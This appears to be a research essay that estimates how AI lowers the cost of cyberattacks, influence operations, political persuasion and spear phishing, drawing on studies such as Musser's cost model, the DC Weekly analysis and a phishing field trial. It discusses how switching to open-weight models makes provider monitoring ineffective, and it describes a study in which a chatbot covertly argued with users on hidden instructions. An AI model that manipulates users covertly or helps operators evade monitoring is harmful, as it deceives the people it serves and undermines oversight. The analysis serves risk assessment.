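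The most common value, $103 million, can't be compared with the $102 million without AI, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. A fairer comparison is with an AI that solves every task on both benchmarks, for which the most common value is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most common value nearly doubles, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. Better data on any one of the four quantities wouldn't narrow the ranges much, because the SaferAI team found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

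The human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed from Claude's by less than 6 per cent on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts also disagreed most with each other on quantities, over questions that a benchmark score can't settle. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, since gangs want a deposit and victims have to take the threat seriously. Others expected newcomers to manage without an established gang, particularly in countries where the law is weak. AI could free gangs to attack more often, but more attacks might also draw more attention from the police.

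In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team deliberately left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference. The two exceptions, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, are also doubtful, because Claude sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess doesn't change. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

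It also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't respond. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, a critic asked whether attacks would multiply once they became very profitable, and then meet stronger defences as losses grew. The person who replied accepted the point but questioned whether asking experts to estimate the total risk directly would be any better, since they interpret even narrow questions differently.

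Experts can also estimate the harm that would follow if AI gained a particular ability. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025 about programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. When respondents assumed that AI able to develop elite exploits was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Evaluators can test whether a model has the ability, and the conditional estimate remains usable when a better model comes out. However, the size of the increase is still opinion, and it comes from a small pilot survey.

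### Adding up wages and prices

A cost model lists the steps of an attack, the hours and money each step takes, and the part that AI could take over. It then calculates the cost per success with and without AI, as the researcher Micah Musser's 2023 model did for online propaganda. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is difficult to find numbers to put in.

Attackers don't publish their staffing, their costs or how often they try, and what they do reveal mostly concerns attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. Without data on failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. Even fairly public facts, such as the share of ransomware victims who pay, are uncertain. The SaferAI team found figures of about 30 per cent from two companies and 56 per cent from a third, Sophos, which may have asked only about each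 victim's worst attack. The team estimated the model's $550,000 ransom by taking an average payment of $106,000 from one Sophos survey, treating it as a median, and multiplying it by the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier one.

One way to test such inputs is to calculate the income they imply. The team's estimates imply that each ransomware gang collects $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. The team found this plausible when compared with a Russian security professional's salary of about $30,000 and the known earnings of one convicted criminal. But this tests only the product of the inputs, because twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same income.

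A sensitivity test changes one input at a time over a plausible range to show which inputs matter. The table applies this test to the invented task above, where a specialist cost 2.9 times as much as the model once checking was included. The lowest wage, $15 an hour, is roughly the Russian salary.

| Input | Central value | Range | Times cheaper with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $100 | $15 to $200 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
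| Success rate of one run | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.6 to 5.1 |
| Token bill for one run | $20 | $80 to $5 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Checking time for one run | 30 minutes | 2 hours to none | 0.9 to 10 |

A figure below 1 means that the model costs more than the specialist. Only the success rate and the checking time can reverse the conclusion that the model saves money. With everything else at its central value, the model stops saving money when its success rate drops below 17.5 per cent.

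Changing one input at a time misses cases in which several are unfavourable at once. A well-defended target, for example, may both lower the success rate and lengthen the checking. With a 10 per cent success rate and two hours of checking, the model costs five and a half times as much as the specialist. A Monte Carlo simulation can include such combinations, but only if its builder specifies how the inputs vary together.

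### How fast the figures age

Token bills change faster than wages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They work for Epoch AI. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. After m months, a task that now costs $20 would therefore cost

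$20 / 13^(m/12),

which is $1.54 after a year and 43 cents after 18 months.

The true rate could be very different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall only 5- to 10-fold a year, which would leave the task at between 63 cents and $1.79 after 18 months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The rate also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for something no rival offers. If the rate slows steadily, a newly possible $20 task would cost about 15 cents after 18 months, while one that has been possible for two years would cost about $1.96.

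None of Roodman and Bye's benchmarks tests hacking. Programming is closer, and *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* reports that prices on one programming benchmark halved every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, depending on how the line was fitted to the same data. On the slowest of those fits, the $20 task would cost 12 cents after 18 months. The low prices may not last, however. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall is a subsidy. Attackers benefit from any such subsidy, but they would pay more if it ended.

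The exact rate makes little difference to the cost of many attacks. In the example with half an hour of checking, the cost per success falls from $140 to $101 if the token bill drops to 43 cents, and to $104 if the bill drops only to $1.96. The specialist's time makes up nearly all of the remaining cost. The cost of scams that depend on people making phone calls would also change little. An attacker who has to work in a laboratory pays for equipment, materials and months of labour, and a cheaper chatbot reduces those costs only if its advice saves time or prevents mistakes.

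Falling fees would affect automated searches of many targets much more. If fees fell 13-fold a year and Xiao and colleagues' agent kept finding flaws at the same rate, its cost per success would drop from $1,738 to $37 after 18 months, and its average profit would rise from $109 to about $1,810. That rate would probably fall, because the programs' owners and rival thieves could run the same search at the same price.

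Attackers can also spend the savings on more attempts. After 18 months, $20 pays for 47 runs instead of one. If each run had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 47 would succeed 91 per cent of the time. But runs at the same task are rarely independent, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail all 47 times. The price trend also can't be used to estimate savings on an attack that no model could carry out 18 months ago, because there is no earlier price to compare.

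## Disinformation: the cost of a post and the cost of a changed mind

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to shift a target audience's opinions. Its operators have to write posts or articles, maintain the accounts and websites that carry them, and get people to read and believe what they publish. Writing is the task that language models can most obviously take over, and its cost is the easiest to estimate.

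### The price of a post

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) modelled the choice between paying people to write social media posts and paying them to review a language model's drafts. A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. If reviewing a draft is a times as fast as writing a post, the labour for each draft costs w/(aL), and the fee for running the model adds IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the operation needs 1/p drafts for each post it publishes. The model saves money when

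(w/(aL) + IC) / p < w/L.

The left side is the cost per success, where a success is a usable draft. Fees are usually small next to wages, and without them the condition reduces to a > 1/p. The speed-up from reviewing instead of writing must exceed the number of drafts needed for each usable post.

Musser's average for w/L is $0.44. Suppose that IC is $0.01, a is 5 and p is 0.5. Each draft then costs $0.088 in labour and $0.01 in fees. A usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs $0.196, which is 55 per cent less than $0.44. The break-even value of p is 0.098/0.44, or about 0.22, so a model can save money even if just over three-quarters of its drafts are unusable.

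In Musser's Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 draws, the break-even value of p averaged about 0.25. With a p of 0.75, the average saving was over 67 per cent, or more than $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. Some governments operate on that scale. From data that Twitter released up to the end of 2021, Musser estimated that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets. But $3 million is not much money for a state, and campaigns that were already automated would save less. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts, for example, were automatic quotations from the Quran.

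These inputs are out of date. The wages come from press reports about two Russian organisations. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at roughly $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, and Cyber Front Z offered $1.41 to $2.78 in 2022. The agency expected its staff to write five or six tweets an hour, while Cyber Front Z expected 20 to 25 comments an hour. Depending on how these figures are combined, a handwritten post costs between $0.06 and $1.91. With the other values as above, AI saves 27 per cent at the low end of that range and 59 per cent at the high end. The range for a, from 2 to 10, is a guess when applied to propagandists, because it rests mainly on studies of programmers who used AI to write code.

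The fees are easier to update. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4, its best model at the time. On OpenAI's price list from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $50, GPT-6 Sol $10 and GPT-6 Luna 50 cents. The hosting company Doubleword charges $3.96 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The table shows the example recalculated at these prices, assuming 500 tokens of instructions for each 40-token post and leaving a and p unchanged.

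| Model | Fee per draft | Cost per usable post | Saving | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 2023 inputs | $0.01 | $0.196 | 55% | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.007 | $0.190 | 57% | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.0014 | $0.179 | 59% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.0008 | $0.178 | 60% | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00007 | $0.176 | 60% | 0.20 |

Even if the model were free, the reviewer's time would limit the saving to 60 per cent. An expensive model can still reduce the saving if it reasons at length. With 500 tokens of reasoning before each post, billed as output, Astra's fee would rise to 3.2 cents a draft and the saving would fall to 45 per cent.

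Better drafts reduce the cost of a post more than cheaper drafts do. If nine drafts in ten are usable, a post made with Sol costs $0.099, a saving of 77 per cent. If the operators also stop reviewing drafts, the cost falls to about $0.0016, roughly 1/280 of the cost of a handwritten post. Musser thought most campaigns of 2023 would keep a reviewer because they cared about quality and consistency, but a campaign that only wants to distract people can skip review.

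### Monitoring and open-weight models

Musser also estimated how much a provider's monitoring adds to the cost, assuming that each account ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If the provider detects a share λ of all drafts, each draft costs an extra $6.84 × λ. Musser found that detecting fewer than one draft in a thousand hardly affects the operation, while detecting one in ten removes any reason to use the model.

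This changes when the operation can switch to an open-weight model. Let p₁ be the usable share for the monitored model and p₂ the share for the open one. If both have the same fees, and P is the cost of a ban, the operation stays with the monitored model only as long as

P × λ < (w/(aL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂.

If p₁ is 0.9 and the open model is 90 per cent as good, p₂ is 0.81 and the right side is about 1.1 cents. The operation then switches to the open model once the provider catches more than about one draft in 630. Better detection beyond that point adds no further cost, so monitoring can add at most 1.2 cents to each post, or about $120,000 over 10 million posts. If the only alternative were to write by hand, the operation would keep using the provider's model until monitoring had added 33 cents a post, or $3.3 million. If the open model were just as good as the provider's, monitoring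 could not add any cost.

Musser counts only what monitoring costs the propagandist. A provider that watches an operation for months may also learn who runs it and where else it posts, which is useful even if it deters nobody. The provider also loses that benefit when operators run models on their own machines, as some have done. According to the news site Euromaidan Press, the security company Recorded Future found that the Russian network CopyCop launched more than 200 websites in 2025 using text from models it ran itself, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family.

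### DC Weekly before and after AI

Outsiders can date one Russian influence operation's adoption of AI almost to the day. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September the site copied stories word for word from other outlets, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media.

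Some of the new articles contained notes that the model had added to its output. One named OpenAI's GPT-3, and others mentioned a cynical tone towards NATO or a slant in favour of Republicans. Evidently nobody was reading every article before it was published. Skipping that review saved the operators some of the reviewer's wages, which make up most of the cost in Musser's estimates, but it also left investigators a record of the operators' instructions.

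After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues used that period because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the change. Nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, but if spending stayed the same, the cost of an article fell by 58 per cent. This is close to the saving in the example above, probably by coincidence.

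The site had been copying stories, which takes seconds, and hadn't paid for any writing, so AI can hardly have made the writing cheaper. AI may have helped with other steps. The stray notes show that a model scored source stories for importance, which would make choosing them faster. It could also translate Russian material and give mainstream articles the slant the operators wanted, so the site had many more stories to choose from.

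The jump has other possible explanations. The operators may have hired people or received more money in the same month, or may have been recovering from whatever caused the lull. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, and the war gave news sites more to publish. Wack and colleagues ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests whether weekly output jumped at the switch date by more than the trends on either side would predict. It did, but this test can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. The study has no sister site that kept copying, which would have been a useful comparison.

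The average article also mixed more topics. Wack and colleagues used a program to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the mix, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix within single articles, so the site as a whole may not have covered more topics. Between June and October the site also covered guns and crime more, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

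To test whether the switch to AI had reduced quality, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, taken from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers much more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both cases. Professional outlets had written the older text, so this was a harder test for the AI versions than a comparison with what the operation's own staff could have produced. However, the study gave participants the articles to read, while DC Weekly had to attract its own readers.

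### From a post to a reader

Musser's model covers only the cost of producing text. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content they post. If writing makes up a tenth of the budget, a 55 per cent saving on writing cuts the total by 5.5 per cent.

Some older figures suggest that writing was a small part of the work. At its height during the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A team of 400 people produced them. If all 400 worked full time on this campaign, each piece took 16 hours of staff time. The agency's quota would have required 80 to 100 tweets in those hours. Some of the staff surely had other duties, and a meme or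 a false persona takes longer than a tweet, but the gap is so wide that they must have spent much of their time on something other than writing.

Publishing a post also doesn't mean that anyone sees it. Posts that spread articles from Doppelganger, another Russian campaign, got at most a handful or so of views each, an analyst at Recorded Future told CyberScoop. At five views a post, handwritten text at $0.44 a post costs $88 per thousand views, and text at $0.196 costs $39. Legitimate advertising costs about as much. YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip cost about $50 per thousand showings in the 2024 election, according to political practitioners consulted for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Without a reviewer, the text for a thousand views would cost about 30 cents, but the operation would still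 have to replace the accounts that platforms remove.

Wack and colleagues count more than a dozen false stories that spread from DC Weekly, all carefully made. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The researchers think the site's thousands of other articles served mainly to make it look real. AI made those articles more original and more numerous, but the spread of the false stories depended on the stories themselves and on the people who shared them.

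An operation benefits more from volume if it wants to drown out a discussion than if it wants to win it. Drowning out a discussion doesn't require readers to believe anything, so nearly all of the saving on text lowers the cost of achieving that goal.

### Paying people to talk to a chatbot

Chatbots can also argue with people one at a time, which used to require a paid worker for every conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to win over an American voter with a chatbot. They first used surveys to measure how much a conversation changed people's views. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support was about 13 percentage points higher right after the conversation and about 5 points higher roughly a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making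 the same case worked equally well. In another experiment, on three issues, a newer model was no more persuasive overall than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

They then tried to recruit people to talk through advertisements on Meta's platforms, including a version that offered $1 for a chat. They also worked out the price of a conversation on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by the lasting effect of 5 points.

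| Method | Cost per conversation or showing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. The rest of the money was spent on getting people to take part, so a free model would only lower the $74 to $73 and the $48 to $47.

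A comparison with human labour gives a similar result. At the Russian wages Musser collected, a ten-minute conversation with a propagandist costs between $0.24 and $1.59 in labour. Using a chatbot at 5 cents per conversation instead cuts that labour cost by 79 to 97 per cent. It cuts the total cost by 5 to 39 per cent, depending on the wage and the method of recruitment.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over advertising depends almost entirely on how much Chen and colleagues discount the effect of advertisements. People in a survey have to watch the video, whereas real viewers look away, so they asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive outside the survey. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, citing the small effects of real campaigns and experts' habit of overestimating persuasion. They didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all.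 With their other figures, an advertisement that keeps a share d of its survey effect costs $1/d per persuaded voter, which is $100 at 1 per cent and about $7 at 14 per cent. Advertising is cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot if d exceeds about 2 per cent.

It also seems right to discount the chatbot's estimated effect somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that people who arrived through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants had, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect as a result. The range of $48 to $74 is best read as the price of a conversation divided by an optimistic success rate, so it does not establish that chatbots are the cheaper method.

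Reaching enough people is another difficulty. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for some 5,500 votes if all of them took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would bring in 57,000 votes. This is more than the 21,000 Chen and colleagues expect from a month of YouTube advertising, but they think 57,000 may be an upper bound because the advertisement came from a university, and people tend to respond better to university advertisements.

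### How persuasive the conversation is

Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in that calculation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the tuition experiment with four models from 2025. On average, the models raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. The survey measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to $32–$49.

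Expert human persuaders also do worse than AI, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with a series of human persuaders on British policy questions. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well against the AI. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

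Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it had no lead over debaters who had received extra coaching in the meantime. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that instructing models to argue with information made some of them more persuasive and OpenAI's less persuasive.

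This constrains influence operations that use false human accounts, because an account posing as someone's neighbour will not be believed if it answers in 300 words within a second. An operation that slows its chatbot down to look human keeps the saving on labour but probably loses the extra persuasiveness. A chatbot that people know to be AI does not have this problem. Chen and colleagues found that whether their chatbot introduced itself as a person or as an AI made no difference to its effect.

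Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. But even the AI's extra 21 pence is far below the $2.39 or more that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation. Nobody could give more than £1, so the experiment reveals little about how much either would raise from people's own savings.

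Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. If the 13-point effect that Chen and colleagues first measured faded in the same proportion, about 2 points would remain, and each voter still persuaded would have cost between $125 and $190. The effects of advertising also fade, so this doesn't favour either method. But the cost per changed mind depends on when opinions are measured, and an operation pays much less if it can reach people in the last days before a vote.

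### Persuasion inside ordinary use

All these experiments begin with someone who has agreed to discuss a political topic. In everyday use, people may never bring up the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under those conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot service they had built. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

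The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On support for payments of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95 per cent interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on this question.

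The chatbot had few opportunities to mention the policy, even though Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and had chosen a topic that touches on work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the policy. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service, and the share rose to 60 per cent. The chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

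The scarcity of arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only 0.068 after adjusting for people who never received one. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but changed their minds no more than others. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the volume of information.

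Part of the tenfold gap is due to timing. Participants answered the questions right after the open conversation, while many had last encountered a hidden argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, nearly three times the average hidden effect but well under a third of the open effect. This group wasn't randomly chosen, so the figure is only a rough guide.

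A company that already runs a popular chatbot could still produce these small effects cheaply, because it has an audience and adding an instruction costs almost nothing. If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a million users would yield about 10,000 changed positions, with no advertising or recruitment. But the company would lose some of its users' goodwill. People in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the study. An outside propagandist has no such audience, and would have to build a chatbot that people want to use or get control of somebody else's.

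## Phishing emails: cost per message and per click

Phishing emails go straight to people's inboxes, so attackers don't have to find an audience. The emails pose as legitimate mail to get recipients to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Generic phishers send the same message to many people. Spear phishing uses details about one recipient, which makes the message more convincing, but someone used to have to research each victim and write the email. A language model can now do both.

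### A field experiment with 7,741 employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent each of 7,741 employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany one of four kinds of email as part of the university's compulsory phishing training. The Berlin-led team presented the results in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

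The researchers built a program that wrote the AI-personalised emails, starting with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, and open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware turned the results into a profile, picked an invented sender and wrote the message. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the hand-personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining recipients got one of two generic messages, either a password-reset notice adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

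| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0 per cent rate is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4 per cent. The hand-personalised rate is the least certain because it comes from few emails, but its 95 per cent interval, about 17 to 34 per cent, is well above the AI's rate.

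Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but they appear to have counted the hand-written emails as personalised. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the team's institute in Berlin, gives 2.4, which is 10.0 divided by 4.1. Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because the personalised emails went only to employees with some public information online, while 86 per cent of the generic ones went to employees with none, who clicked less.

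The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 got a click, or 5.9 per cent. Compared with that rate, AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8 (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 2.5). The comparison also depends on which generic email is used, as two earlier training campaigns at the university, both about passwords, had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent.

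Czybik and colleagues consider their 10 per cent a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They used small models, and the university had warned staff a week earlier to expect phishing training. But the spam filter was set to let the emails through, which helped the simulated attackers. The emails were also mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, so the rate may not apply to a bank or a factory.

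More information about a person did not produce more clicks. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3 per cent clicked on the AI-personalised email, compared with 12.4 per cent of the others. Generic emails did about equally well in both groups, at 5.5 and 6.0 per cent. Personalisation therefore doubled the click rate for people with shorter profiles but hardly changed it for those with the longest. The researchers think that models given a lot of material paraphrase more and leave out telling details. Their measurements only slightly support this, since the typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17 per cent for the longest profiles and 18 per cent for the rest. Alternatively, prominent academics may be used to ignoring invitations from strangers.

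Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information, from the name of the workplace alone up to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would click rose by 28 per cent with each level, but details that were wrong, vague or out of place made them suspicious. Participants knew that the emails were fake, so the results show what people find convincing rather than how often they click in practice.

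### The cost of a click

The Braunschweig program generated 4,010 personalised emails in 50.5 hours on one graphics processor, or about 45 seconds each. At a rental price of $2 an hour, plus $20 for web searches, the total cost is about $120, or 3 cents an email. The 100 hand-written emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or 7 minutes each. If a click counts as a success, the cost per success is the cost per email divided by the click rate.

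The table applies this to an attacker whose time is worth $20 an hour and one whose time is worth $3. The third method is a generic template that takes an hour to write, goes to 2,000 people and gets clicks from 4 per cent of them.

| Method | Cost per email at $20 an hour | Cost per click at $20 an hour | Cost per click at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | $2.33 | $9.72 | $1.46 |
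| Personalised by AI | $0.03 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Generic template | $0.01 | $0.25 | $0.04 |

AI makes a click on a personalised email 32 times cheaper at a wage of $20 an hour and about five times cheaper at $3 an hour. Mass mail is still cheaper unless the template goes to fewer than about 1,700 people at the higher wage, or fewer than 250 at the lower one.

At the higher wage, the mass-mailed template is cheaper than the AI emails by so little that a small added cost can reverse the order. If sending an email costs one cent, the template costs 50 cents a click and the AI emails cost 40, because the template needs more emails for each click. With the click rates of people who have public information, the template is again slightly cheaper, at 34 cents a click.

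Reading the emails before sending them would add more to the cost. Czybik and colleagues checked every message and removed four that they thought inappropriate. An attacker could skip this step, but spending a minute on each email, at $20 an hour, would raise the cost per click from 30 cents to $3.63.

Attackers also care about the total number of clicks, since the list of targets is often fixed. At a company with 2,000 employees, the template brings 80 clicks for $20 and the AI emails bring 200 for $60, so the extra 120 clicks cost 33 cents each. Writing to everyone by hand would bring about 480 clicks but take 233 hours and cost $4,667, so the 280 clicks beyond what AI delivers would cost more than $16 each. An attacker who needs only one click to get into a network can also send fewer emails. If recipients decide independently, a 95 per cent chance of at least one click requires 74 template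 emails, 29 AI emails or 11 written by hand. Sending fewer emails gives the victims fewer chances to notice and report the attack.

### Why AI matched the experts in another study

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no such gap between AI and human writers in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in a journal in February 2026. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. Adapted spam got clicks from 12 per cent of recipients. An email by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54 per cent, and AI emails that people could correct before sending reached 56 per cent.

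Much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Heiding and colleagues compared AI with a well-targeted template. Their experts wrote one email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to everyone in their group. Czybik and colleagues compared AI with real spear phishing, for which the Braunschweig researcher wrote a new email to each person, although the researcher spent only seven minutes on each victim.

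A formatting mistake also stretched the link over a large block of text in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38 per cent. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The samples are also too small to establish that AI and the experts are equally good, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference in their click rates runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the AI's.

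Heiding and colleagues also used better AI than the Braunschweig program did. They used GPT-4o to research people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them, with instructions they had refined at length. Their program found accurate and sufficient information in 88 per cent of cases. The largest model in the Braunschweig program had only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their local models had.

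The way the volunteers were recruited raised click rates for every kind of email. They came from university campuses and mailing lists, had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card, and had stated their university and field. Many were students, who would find an offer of research work attractive even from a stranger. The staff in Braunschweig had told the researchers nothing about themselves and had just read a warning about phishing. These differences help explain why volunteers clicked on even the adapted spam at three times the rate that the Braunschweig staff clicked on generic mail.

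Together, the two studies suggest that AI personalisation clearly beats generic mail, but whether it beats a careful human writer depends on the model and on how much care the human takes. Both studies used models that are now old. If a current model matched the hand-written emails' 24 per cent click rate at 4 cents a message, each click would cost 17 cents. That is less than the template's 25 cents with labour at $20 an hour, but four times the template's cost with labour at $3 an hour.

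### The claim of fifty times the profit

Heiding and colleagues also conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. In their model,

profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w,

where m is the money from a successful theft ($136), p the click rate, q the chance that a click leads to a theft, and t the hours spent on each email. C is a cent for sending plus, with AI, 4 cents for running the models. The wage w is what the attacker could earn elsewhere. Nobody has good data on q, so they borrowed the rates at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into customers: 0.6 per cent in the worst industry, 2.35 at the median and 7.9 in the best.

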